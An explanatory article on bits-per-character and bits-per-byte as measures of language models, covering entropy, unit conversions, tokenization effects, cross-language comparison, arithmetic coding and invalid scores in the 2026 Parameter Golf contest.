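# Bits-per-character: how it measures a language model, and what it says about interpreting character-level models

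## Character-level language models and the bit as a unit of surprise

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A character-level language model reads one character at a time, such as a letter, a space or a punctuation mark, and then gives a probability to every character that could come next. The usual score for such a model is bits-per-character (BPC), the average number of bits the model needs to encode each character of a text it has not seen. A lower score means better prediction.

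Some researchers build character-level models to predict text well. Others want to find out what a network learns about language without being told what a word is. BPC measures prediction directly, but its bearing on the second question is less obvious. The bit entered the study of communication through Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treated the meaning of a message as irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting it. Shannon was concerned instead with the set of possible messages and how probable each one was.

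### One step, and then the next

A character-level model works with a fixed alphabet of K symbols. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, describe the usual neural network setup. The network receives the current character as a list of K numbers, all zero except for a 1 in that character's place. It combines this list with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state. From the new state it computes K scores, one for each symbol. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which are the probabilities for the next character. The network repeats these steps for each character. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers the network uses to combine its inputs, so that the characters that actually come next get higher probabilities.

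The probabilities of single characters multiply. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, use this to ask how likely a model finds the ending "-ion" after "edit":

p(ion | edit) = p(i | edit) × p(o | editi) × p(n | editio)

The upright bar means "given that the text so far is". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three probabilities are 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. The ending as a whole then has probability 1/128. A text of n characters works the same way:

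P(c₁ c₂ … cₙ) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | c₁ … cₙ₋₁)

After a few thousand characters, this product is too small for a reader to interpret or for a computer to store as a standard floating-point number. Taking the logarithm solves both problems by turning the product into a sum.

### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The surprisal of a character is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

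surprisal = −log₂ p = log₂ (1/p)

A character with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one with probability 1/16 carries 4. The surprise is zero for a character the model gave probability 1 and infinite for one it gave probability 0. The ending "-ion" above carries 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits, which matches its probability of 1/128, or 2 to the power of −7.

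Stone's tutorial *Information Theory* (2018) describes a bit as the information a traveller needs at a fork between two equally likely roads. Four forks in a row lead to sixteen destinations, so an outcome with probability 1/16 carries 4 bits. Stone also warns against confusing a bit with a binary digit, the 0 or 1 in a computer's memory. A binary digit can hold one bit of information, as a pint bottle can hold a pint of milk, but it may hold much less. A single character can therefore carry 0.15 bits, even though no file contains 0.15 of a digit.

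Entropy is the average surprisal of a source for someone who knows its true probabilities. For a source with probabilities P(x) it is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is the sum of each outcome's surprisal multiplied by its probability. Stone gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, so the coin's entropy is 0.469 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. For a fixed number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, so an alphabet of 27 symbols cannot have an entropy above log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character.

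Each character in written language depends on those before it, so knowing them reduces uncertainty about what comes next. Shannon proved that the entropy of the next character never rises as more of the preceding text is known, and that it approaches a limit. This limit is the entropy rate of the source, the lowest BPC any predictor could reach on it. Researchers can only estimate the entropy rate of English.

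A model does not have the true probabilities P. It has its own, Q. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when the source produces the characters and the model sets the prices:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

As The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* sets out, this quantity splits into two parts:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that result from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same. For Stone's coin, a model that gives heads and tails 1/2 each averages 1 bit per toss, of which 0.469 is the coin's entropy and 0.531 is the divergence. A model that reverses the coin's probabilities, giving heads 0.1, averages about 3 bits.

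We can calculate both parts for a coin, but nobody knows P for English, so researchers run the model over a long unseen text and use the average surprisal as an estimate of the cross-entropy. BPC is this estimate, and it combines the two parts in one number. Lascarides's lecture slides, *Language Models*, ask students whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 is good and answer that there is no way to tell, because the model may be good or the text may be easy. Comparing two models on the same text partly solves this problem. The entropy of the source is the same for both, so any difference between their cross-entropies comes from their gaps.

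### Four kinds of predictor

An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from counts of what followed the last few symbols in its training text. Shannon made samples from such models by hand. He opened a book at random and noted a letter, opened it somewhere else and read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the one after it. With two letters of context instead of one, the results included "WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS". Modern versions smooth their counts, setting aside some probability for sequences that never occurred in training. Without smoothing, a single new combination would carry infinitely many bits of surprise. Karpathy and colleagues trained an n-gram model with 20 characters of context whose counts take up 3 gigabytes, while their largest recurrent network takes up 11 megabytes.

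A recurrent network replaces the table of counts with the hidden state described above, which it updates by the same rule at every character. In principle, the state can carry useful information from any earlier character, but plain recurrent networks are hard to train to retain information for long.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with a set of memory cells beside the hidden state. At every character each cell follows the rule

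new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

where the gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh each time. With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, a cell holds its value over many characters. A third gate controls how much of the cell shows in the hidden state.

A transformer, the design behind most current large language models, computes a weighted mix of the numbers it holds for earlier positions within a window, instead of keeping one such running state. It does this at each position and repeats it through a stack of layers. The weights depend on the text, so at a closing bracket the model can directly use information from the opening bracket far behind it.

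### Characters, bytes and tokens

A character is a letter, digit, space or symbol as a reader sees it. A byte is a unit of storage with 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the common way of storing text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and other characters take up to four, so "café" has four characters and five bytes. Papers don't always distinguish the two. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, call their field "byte (character) level language modelling", although their model takes bytes as input. The difference hardly matters for English prose, but it matters a good deal for Greek or Russian, where each letter takes more than one byte.

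A token is a longer chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads as a single symbol. For example, "going" might become "go" and "ing". Most large language models read tokens, and Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022) note in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* that people typically prefer models of words or word fragments to models of characters in many applications. Findings about the inside of a character-level model therefore may not apply to the systems most people use.

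### The texts behind the scores

A handful of texts come up again and again in this field.

| Text | What it contains | Size | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | Wikipedia prose without markup | 100,000,000 characters | 27 |
| enwik8 | raw Wikipedia with markup | 100,000,000 bytes | 256 possible byte values |
| *War and Peace* | Tolstoy's novel in English | 3,258,246 characters | 87 |
| Linux kernel | source code, mostly in the language C | 6,206,996 characters | 101 |
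| Amazon reviews | over 82 million product reviews | over 38 billion bytes | 256 possible byte values |

The two Wikipedia files come from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, who made them for testing compression programs. According to his *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006), enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006, including timestamps, tables, web links and the brackets that mark links between articles. For text8 he removed all this along with footnotes, made every letter lower case and spelled out the digits, so that "20" became "two zero". He then replaced each remaining run of characters outside a to z with a single space. He wanted the text to be comparable with the 27-symbol texts that psychologists and engineers had used when they asked people to guess the next letter. The cleaning shrinks enwik8 to about 74 million bytes, so text8 includes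 text from further articles to reach 100 million.

Karpathy and colleagues did not use the Wikipedia data because it mixes ordinary language with markup. They wanted texts at opposite ends of the scale from loose to strict structure, so they chose a novel and program code. They held out about 300,000 characters of each for the final test. Radford and colleagues wanted a model that represents the sentiment of a review, so they trained on reviews, and they used far more text than the others.

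### What it means to interpret a model

Interpreting a model here means stating what its internal parts track and how those parts produce its predictions. The parts are usually units, which are the single numbers in the hidden state or the memory cells. A complete statement might be that a unit is high between an opening and a closing quotation mark, and that it raises the probability of a closing mark while it is high.

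Showing that a model's hidden state contains some information takes different evidence from showing that the model uses it. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez looked for what each unit responds to by feeding the training text back into their model and listing the five places where the unit responded most strongly. Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to read off a property such as noun or verb from the hidden state after the last letter of a word. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the state, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires intervening in the model, as Radford and colleagues did when they fixed the value of one unit and looked at how the generated reviews changed.

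All of these researchers trained a network in the ordinary way and analysed it afterwards. In *Input Switched Affine Networks*, Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) contrast this with designing a network so that people can follow its arithmetic from the start. They expect networks designed this way to usually perform somewhat worse.

Character-level models suit both approaches, partly because the alphabet is small. Hahn and Baroni's English character models assign probabilities to 60 symbols at each step, few enough for a person to look at them all. Their word-level comparison models have a vocabulary of 50,000. Foerster and colleagues give their network a separate table of weights for every input symbol, which takes 27 tables on text8 but would be impractical for a vocabulary of words.

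A character-level model also starts without a list of words. If part of the network responds to the ends of words, it has learned word boundaries from the statistics of the text. Hahn and Baroni made this harder by deleting the spaces. A fixed vocabulary also leaves words out. In their German test of nouns against verbs, 92.3% of the words were missing from the word-level model's vocabulary, whereas a character-level model can read any string of letters, including newly invented words.

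Finally, character-level models are practical to inspect. They compute a new set of internal values after every character, so a researcher can print a passage and colour each character by the value of one cell. Karpathy and colleagues did this on a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. A cell that switches on inside quotation marks then shows up as a solid patch of colour.

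## How bits-per-character is computed

Before training, researchers set aside part of the text for validation and testing. Karpathy and colleagues used 80% of *War and Peace* for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the test. Researchers use the validation text to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Those decisions favour the validation text, so the reported score should come from the test text, which played no part in them. A much smaller share is enough when the collection is large. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) split 40 gigabytes of Amazon reviews in the ratio 1000 to 1 to 1, which still left about 40 megabytes for the test.

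The trained model then reads the test text from left to right. At each position the evaluation program looks up the probability that the model gave to the character that actually comes next, feeds the model that true character, however unlikely the model found it, and moves on. It converts each probability to a surprisal, adds the surprisals up and divides by the number of characters, n:

BPC = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P(cᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

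Take an invented case in which a model gives the four characters of a string the probabilities 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2.

| Character | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/16 | 4 | 2.773 |
| 2nd | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 4th | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Whole string | 1/256 | 8 | 5.545 |
| Average per character | | 2 | 1.386 |

The string has a total surprisal of 8 bits, or 2 BPC, and half of those bits come from the first character. Its perplexity is 2² = 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely characters. The program has to take the logarithms before it averages. The plain average of the four probabilities is 0.328, which has a surprisal of only 1.61 bits, because averaging first reduces the effect of the one character to which the model gave a low probability.

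### Bits and nats

The last column of the table uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. Most machine-learning software computes its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, in nats. One nat is log₂ e bits, or about 1.443, so Puri and colleagues multiply the loss by log₂ e to get BPC. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, gives the same result. Their largest network's score of 1.038 BPC corresponds to a loss of about 0.72 nats.

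Papers do not always state the unit. Karpathy and colleagues report "cross-entropy loss" without one, but the size of their numbers suggests they are probably using nats. Their simplest model predicts each character of *War and Peace* from the single character before it and has a loss of 2.399. Counts of letter pairs in English put the entropy of a letter, given only the letter before it, at more than 3 bits, even in a 27-symbol alphabet with no capitals or punctuation. A model with one character of context could hardly average 2.399 bits on a novel with 87 symbols. If the loss is in nats, it equals 3.46 bits, which is plausible.

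The best scores also suggest that the losses are in nats. The lowest loss on the novel is 1.077, from a network trained on about 2.6 million characters. If that were in bits, the network would have done better than the 1.23 BPC that Hahn and Baroni cite as a strong 2018 result on Wikipedia text. The texts differ, so this is weaker evidence, but 1.55 bits, the same loss converted from nats, is more believable for a small network.

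The table below gives the main scores in both units. The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

| Model | *War and Peace*, as printed | In bits, if printed in nats | Linux kernel, as printed | In bits, if printed in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 1 character of context | 2.399 | 3.46 | 2.702 | 3.90 |
| n-gram, 20 characters of context | 1.195 | 1.72 | 0.889 | 1.28 |
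| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 1.56 | 0.840 | 1.21 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 1.55 | 0.829 | 1.20 |

Models rank in the same order whether their loss is measured in nats or bits. But the same loss is a 31% lower number in nats than in bits, so comparing a loss in nats directly with a BPC score from another paper is misleading.

Karpathy and colleagues also estimated how much the scores depend on which characters are in the test set. They resampled the test text 100 times and found a standard deviation below 0.004, or about 0.006 bits on the reading above. With about 300,000 test characters, a difference of a few hundredths of a bit is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling.

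### Alphabet, markup and spaces

Simplifying the text can also lower the score without any improvement in the model. A model that spreads its probability evenly needs 6.44 bits per character on the 87 symbols of *War and Peace*, against 4.75 on the 27 of text8. Trained models do much better than this, so the size of the alphabet matters mainly because it affects which distinctions a model has to predict, such as whether a letter is a capital. Hahn and Baroni lower-cased everything and limited each alphabet to the language's most frequent characters. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018), Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues replaced each character that occurred fewer than 100 times in training with one shared "unknown" symbol, because they judged such characters too rare to matter for their results.

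A change to the text that keeps all the information, however, can leave scores comparable. In Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest, OpenAI asked people to train the best language model possible within 16 megabytes and ten minutes on eight graphics processors. OpenAI scored entries in bits-per-byte (BPB), the total number of bits divided by the number of bytes in the stored text. According to its report *What Parameter Golf taught us*, one entrant moved capitalisation into separate tokens, so that a program could restore the original text exactly, but divided by the number of bytes in the original. The model still had to predict the capitals, so its score stayed comparable with the others.

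Markup and code can raise or lower a score. With one character of context, the Linux kernel takes more bits per character than *War and Peace* (3.90 against 3.46), but with the best LSTM it takes fewer (1.21 against 1.56). Code is harder to predict than prose from the previous character alone, but easier when the model can use longer context. On a file such as enwik8, which mixes prose with markup, the average therefore depends on how much of each the file contains and on how well the model uses distant context.

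The effect of spaces is easier to measure, because Hahn and Baroni trained networks both with and without them.

| Language | BPC without spaces | BPC with spaces |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.62 | 1.32 |
| German | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Italian | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Hahn and Baroni give two reasons for the difference. Spaces are easy to predict, so they pull the average down, and they also help a model predict the characters around them. A rough calculation suggests that the first reason accounts for most of the difference. If one character in six of an English text is a space, a 600-character passage takes 600 × 1.32 = 792 bits with its 100 spaces and 500 × 1.62 = 810 bits without them. The totals are close, so the score rises mainly because the total is divided by fewer characters. A perfect predictor would need no more bits for the shorter version, since deleting spaces adds no information. The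 network needed slightly more, which fits the second reason. The comparison is approximate because Hahn and Baroni did not separately tune the networks with spaces.

### How much context the model has

The formula conditions each character on everything before it, but in practice a program cuts the test text into pieces. Puri and colleagues cut theirs into 16 long pieces. They set the network's hidden state to zero at the start of each piece and carried it through the rest, although they had trained the network on 256 characters at a time. Only the first characters of each piece lack context, and they are too few to affect the average. If a program resets the state every 256 characters, the model loses its context hundreds of times in every 100,000 characters.

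A transformer reads a window of fixed length, so its score depends on how the test text is divided into windows. The starting program in the Parameter Golf contest used separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The first token of each block had no context, and the average token had about 512 tokens before it. Many entrants switched to a sliding window, which they moved forward 64 tokens at a time. They scored only the 64 new tokens, so each had at least 960 tokens of context. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of the contest, reports that this lowered BPB by 0.032 with the same model. It also takes 16 times as many passes through the network.

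Over six weeks, the contest's best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 BPB. The gain of 0.032 from changing how the score was measured equals about a fifth of that improvement. Two papers that test the same network with different amounts of context can report scores that differ by more than many design changes would produce.

### Models that learn during the test

In dynamic evaluation, the model keeps training on test text that it has already predicted. The program scores a chunk of text, updates the model's weights on it, and moves to the next. If an unusual name or style of punctuation recurs, the model gets better at predicting it. The score remains a fair measure of prediction because each probability still depends only on earlier text.

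A normal, or static, score measures a model with one fixed set of weights. Dynamic evaluation updates the weights during the test, so its score measures the weights together with the update procedure. Comparing the two kinds of score gives the dynamic model an advantage. Dynamic evaluation also makes interpretation harder, because the network at the end of the test is no longer the one whose units a researcher may have examined.

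Parameter Golf entrants called their version test-time training. OpenAI accepted an entry that followed a "score first" rule, adapting only to chunks it had already scored and returning to the original weights at the start of each new document. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count 413 submissions that used test-time training within the rules, and these averaged 0.143 BPB lower than the rest. They warn against attributing this difference to the technique, because entries that adopted it late also included every earlier improvement.

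A program must score a piece of text before adjusting the model to it. Otherwise, the model is tested on text it has already been fitted to. In practice, it can be hard to tell acceptable adjustment from memorising the test set. One participant, Maio, describes in *Return to the Competition* how he fitted 1,536 parameters to every 96 tokens during evaluation, which brought his score down to 0.66 BPB. He worried that such fitting at some point becomes memorisation, and decided not to submit that version. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected that test data had leaked into them.

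### Converting the score of a token model

The loss of a token model is an average per token. To turn it into BPC, divide by the average number of characters in a token and convert nats to bits. A loss of 2.8 nats per token at 4.5 characters per token gives:

2.8 ÷ 4.5 = 0.622 nats per character

0.622 × 1.443 = 0.90 bits per character

The same conversion works from perplexity. The blogger bauwenst, in *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity*, derives this formula:

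BPC = (number of tokens ÷ number of characters) × log₂ (perplexity per token)

In the example, the perplexity per token is e^2.8, or about 16.4. Its base-2 logarithm is 4.04 bits per token, and dividing by 4.5 gives 0.90 again.

Without the conversion, scores per token are misleading, because a model that cuts the text into smaller pieces makes more predictions and each one is easier. Taylor and McCoy ran eighteen models on the same Wikipedia text. The Mixtral models split it into 328,704 tokens, 13.8% more than the Llama 3 models' 288,768. When Taylor and McCoy spread each model's total loss over the Llama 3 token count, the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B rose from 4.10 to 4.99. Mixtral had scored better than Google's Gemma 3 27B before the adjustment (4.10 against 4.74), but it scored slightly worse afterward (4.99 against 4.90).

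Longer tokens do not automatically improve a score. Paudel and Sheshappanavar explain that many entrants in Parameter Golf replaced a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens with one of 8,192. The average token grew from about 2.4 bytes to 3.7. If the loss per token had stayed the same, BPB would have fallen by 35%. But a longer token carries more information, so the loss per token rose and offset part of the gain.

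### One text, many tokenizations

The 0.90 BPC in the example is an upper bound on what the same model would score as a predictor of characters. A token model gives probabilities to sequences of tokens, and several sequences can spell the same text. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 ways in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, can produce "Hello, world". The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always picks the same one, which they call the canonical tokenization. The usual evaluation scores this sequence and ignores the others. The probability of the text is the sum over all of them:

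P(text) = Σ P(token sequence), over every sequence that spells the text

The canonical sequence is one term of this sum, so its probability is at most that of the text, and its surprisal is therefore at least that of the text.

Using a token model to predict the next character directly does not work well either. Given the opening "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.98 to the token for a space followed by "one". If the opening already ends with the space, the probability of "one" drops to 0.0000005. The word's surprisal rises from 0.03 bits to about 21, although the text is the same. This happens because GPT-2's tokenizer normally joins a space to the word after it, so a separate space followed by "one" is rare in its training data.

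Vieira and colleagues get round this by keeping track of many token sequences at once. For the text so far, they collect each sequence that spells it, and they allow the last token to run past the end. They call this collection a covering. For "Hello, worl" it holds 36,608 sequences, but a single one, which ends in the token for "world", has about 98% of the probability. The chance that the next character is "d" is then a ratio:

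P(d | Hello, worl) = P(covering of "Hello, world") ÷ P(covering of "Hello, worl")

Coverings can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so the practical version of the method extends the sequences one character at a time and keeps only the K most probable groups. The sequences in a group differ only in an unfinished last token.

Four models were tested on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, with each byte treated as a character. The right-hand column gives the scores for K = 128.

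| Model | BPB, canonical tokenization only | BPB, summed over tokenizations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.635 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.761 |
| phi-4 (14B) | 0.68 | 0.562 |

The scores fall by 16% to 19%. Keeping just two groups gives almost the same results as keeping 128. Vieira and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the probability that the models assign to other tokenizations, and partly to the canonical tokenization often not being the most probable. The effect is small for a short phrase such as "Hello, world", because almost all of its probability is on the canonical tokenization. The losses add up in a long text, reaching about 500 bits over 4,000 bytes for the smallest model.

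The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because the sample is only four thousand bytes. The 95% interval for the smallest model's canonical score runs from 0.69 to 0.83. The four models rank the same in both columns. A character-level model has no such gap, since each text has only one spelling in characters. Comparing a character-level model with a token model on converted scores therefore puts the token model at a disadvantage.

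### Bits-per-byte

For any text, the two measures differ only in what they divide by:

BPB = BPC × (number of characters ÷ number of bytes)

If a model encodes "café" (4 characters, 5 bytes) in 10 bits, it scores 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 BPC and 10 ÷ 5 = 2 BPB. Russian letters take two bytes each, so the BPB of a Russian text is little more than half its BPC. A byte-level model predicts each letter in two steps. The first byte is usually easy to predict because it has only two possible values for ordinary Russian letters, so most of the surprisal falls on the second.

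The loss of such a byte-level model is already an average per byte, so dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2 gives BPB. For the same reason, published "BPC" scores on enwik8, a file its author measured in bytes, are often actually BPB.

For token models, BPB has the practical advantage that the number of bytes in a stored file leaves no room for argument. The file *loss eval* from nanochat, a program for training small chat models that Andrej Karpathy published in 2025, shows how the calculation looks in current training code. The program adds up the loss of all test tokens in nats. Separately, it looks up how many bytes each token stands for and adds those up as well. At the end it divides once:

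BPB = total nats ÷ (ln 2 × total bytes)

According to a comment in the code, the plain average loss changes with vocabulary size, while this number allows fair comparison between vocabularies. In the Mintlify documentation, the program reports separate scores for training and validation text. A validation score far above the training score suggests that the model has fitted the training text too closely.

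Special tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of a document, do not stand for any text, so the program gives them a length of zero bytes and leaves their loss out of the total. Cotterell and colleagues instead include the end marker that their models have to predict after each utterance, counting it as one more character in their BPC. The choice makes almost no difference on long documents, but it can matter on a test set of short sentences.

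Bits-per-byte (BPB), which Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe as "tokenizer-agnostic", is a unit that puts all vocabularies on one scale. A model's score in BPB still depends on the tokenizer when the program computing it counts only the canonical tokenization. In a test by Vieira and colleagues, this shortcut added between 0.12 and 0.17 BPB, depending on the model.

### Comparing languages

Neither BPC nor BPB works well for comparing results across languages, because writing systems use different numbers of characters for the same content. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of the Czech word "puč" and its German equivalent "Putsch". The final sound takes one letter in Czech and four in German. If a model needs 12 bits for each word, its BPC is 4 on the Czech word and 2 on the German one, even though it predicted both equally well. BPB also depends on the storage format, since "č"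 takes two bytes and each letter of "Putsch" takes one.

They solved this by training and testing models on translated text, the proceedings of the European Parliament, in which each utterance appears in all 21 languages. They divided the total number of bits for an utterance in, say, French by the number of characters in the English version, so that every language had the same denominator. The choice of English is arbitrary, because using another language would only multiply all the scores by a constant.

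Measuring bits per English character changes the ranking. Their LSTM has a lower BPC on French (about 0.78) and Italian (0.82) than on English (0.85), but French uses more characters for the same content. Per English character, French takes 0.92 bits and Italian 0.96, which makes English the easiest of the 21 languages. The same caution applies to the scores of Hahn and Baroni, whose networks have a lower BPC on German and Italian than on English. Their training texts also differed in content and size, so we cannot tell from the scores which language is easier to predict.

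Languages with more grammatical endings tend to take more bits on the fairer measure. The rank correlation between the number of bits and the number of inflected forms a language's grammar distinguishes is 0.59. When Cotterell and colleagues replaced each word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared. Finnish fell from 1.05 bits per English character to 0.79, while English fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Cotterell and colleagues leave open whether the endings carry extra information or are predictable in ways the models failed to learn. They also note that much of the text was translated from English and that translators tend to simplify, so the other languages may look easier than they are.

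## Why better prediction means a smaller file, and why that became the yardstick

A BPC score is also the size in bits of the compressed text, divided by the number of characters. Arithmetic coding, a method that Rissanen and Pasco published in the 1970s, uses a model's probabilities to encode text as a string of bits. The string's length is almost exactly the total surprisal of the text, so a model with half the BPC produces a file half the size.

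### Arithmetic coding

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It runs the model to get a probability for every possible first character and divides the interval into one slice per character, each as wide as that character's probability. It keeps the slice for the text's first character. Then it feeds that character to the model, gets probabilities for the second character, and divides the kept slice in proportion to them.

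The table follows the invented four-character string from the earlier BPC calculation. The positions of the slices are also invented, because they depend on the order of the symbols in the alphabet.

| Character | Probability | Interval that the encoder keeps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/16 | 0.5 to 0.5625 | 1/16 |
| 2nd | 1/4 | 0.515625 to 0.53125 | 1/64 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 0.515625 to 0.5234375 | 1/128 |
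| 4th | 1/2 | 0.51953125 to 0.5234375 | 1/256 |

The final width is the product of the four probabilities. The encoder can identify the string by writing down one number from the final interval. Each binary digit after the point halves the range in which the number can lie, so eight digits narrow it to a range of width 1/256. The digits 10000101 stand for 133/256, or 0.51953125, and every number that begins with them lies in the final interval. The string therefore takes 8 bits, the same as its total surprisal.

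Most intervals do not line up with binary digits this neatly, so the file is slightly longer. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) puts the extra length at about one bit for the whole text, assuming unlimited precision, which is negligible for a long file. Arithmetic coding lets many predictable characters share one digit. A code that gave each character its own whole number of digits would add far more than one bit, because a character with a surprisal of 0.15 bits would still take a full digit.

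The decoder has the number and an identical copy of the model. It runs the model, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into the same slices, and finds that 0.51953125 lies between 0.5 and 0.5625. The character assigned to that slice is the first in the text, so the decoder writes it down, feeds it to the model and repeats the procedure inside the slice. It stops at an end marker or after an agreed number of characters.

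Both copies of the model have to produce exactly the same probabilities. If another processor rounds one probability differently, the decoder may pick the wrong slice, and everything after that point can be garbage. *cmix-obias*, a compression program written for a contest described below, comes with a three-second test for this problem, which checks whether a processor approximates reciprocals the same way as the machine that made the file.

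### What wrong probabilities cost

Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy of the source. Arithmetic coding comes within about a bit of this limit if the model has the true probabilities. If the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, the file is longer, and the average number of extra bits per character is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

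For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, encoding a million tosses with a model that gives heads and tails 1/2 each takes about 531,000 more bits than encoding them with the true probabilities. On enwik8, which has 100 million bytes, a difference of 0.01 in the score changes the compressed size by a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

Cross-entropy is also what language-model training reduces. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) concludes that learning to compress well is equivalent to language modelling. The sum of the surprisals gives the size of the compressed file, so there is no need to build it.

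### The case for scoring models in bits

Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that compressing text well is as hard as the main problems of artificial intelligence. A speech recogniser, for example, has to assign a higher probability to "recognize speech" than to "reckon eyes peach", which sounds similar. A good compressor has to do the same. Mahoney also claimed that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. This is plausible for a perfect model, which would assign the right probability to every possible reply and could answer by picking one at random according to those probabilities. But we can't infer from this how much a model gains by moving from 1.2 BPC to 1.1.

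A narrower argument for the score, which does not depend on the Turing test, is that a model gets its best score on average only by assigning the true probabilities. Many other scores lack this property, as the same coin shows.

| Stated probability of heads | Correct guesses | Average probability given to the outcome | Average surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 90% | 0.508 | 0.977 |
| 0.90 (true) | 90% | 0.820 | 0.469 |
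| 0.99 | 90% | 0.892 | 0.677 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 0.900 | infinite |

All four forecasts favour heads, so counting correct guesses cannot separate them. Averaging the probability given to the outcome rewards exaggeration, because the forecast that rules out tails scores best. Of the three measures, only average surprisal is best when the forecast matches the true probability.

This holds only on average, so a wrong model can still score better by luck on a short text. Other scores also reward true probabilities, such as the squared error that meteorologists use to grade rain forecasts. Surprisal suits text better because it depends only on the probability given to the character that came next, and because its total is the length of a real file.

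Another advantage is that the encoder has to encode every character, so the score includes the passages a model predicts badly, and nobody has to choose which questions belong in the test. The drawback is that a bit saved on a web link counts as much as a bit saved on the meaning of a sentence. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk about the best-known compression contest, Fraser (2026) asks whether the winning programs learn syntax and semantics or just formatting.

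### Why convincing samples are weaker evidence

People often judge a language model by reading text it generates. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy published a blog post with samples from character-level recurrent networks, including imitations of Shakespeare and Linux code. Goldberg replied in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models* that many readers were impressed for the wrong reasons.

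Goldberg took the same Shakespeare text and counted which characters followed each run of n characters. To generate text, his program looked up the last n characters and drew the next character with probability proportional to its count. All of this took about 30 lines of Python. With n = 4 the output read like English, and with n = 7 or n = 10 he judged it as good as Karpathy's examples.

Goldberg did not smooth his counts, so on a new play his model would eventually give zero probability to the character that came next, and an encoder using the model could not encode that character. This flaw does not show up in the samples, because a model never generates a character to which it gives zero probability. A program that printed a stored play would produce even better samples, but it could not predict any other text.

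Samples can still reveal a specific weakness. When Goldberg trained his models on Linux code, the output was junk at n = 10 and quite good at n = 20, except that the brackets and indentation were wrong. The brackets in Karpathy's samples matched, which impressed Goldberg because a program can't keep track of brackets by looking only at the last few characters. He added that this assumed the samples weren't cherry-picked, an assumption that isn't needed when a model is scored on a whole test text.

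### Invalid scores in Parameter Golf

Requiring a working decoder also guards against cheating and mistakes. The decoder has to reconstruct the text from the file alone, so it cannot use a character before decoding it. The slices must fit side by side in the interval, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

Parameter Golf, the 2026 contest scored in BPB, had no such safeguard. The evaluation program added up surprisals by formula, and no decoder had to recover the text. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, an account by the participant leon2k2k2k, describes how several impressive scores turned out to be invalid.

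Some entries used information about the token they were predicting. They kept a running count of which tokens followed which, and used it to raise the probability of likely continuations. But one part of the program checked whether the next token continued the current word before deciding whether to apply the adjustment. A decoder could not make this check, because it would not have decoded the next token yet. Participants later removed the faulty parts, and the final record kept a part that used only the previous 16 tokens.

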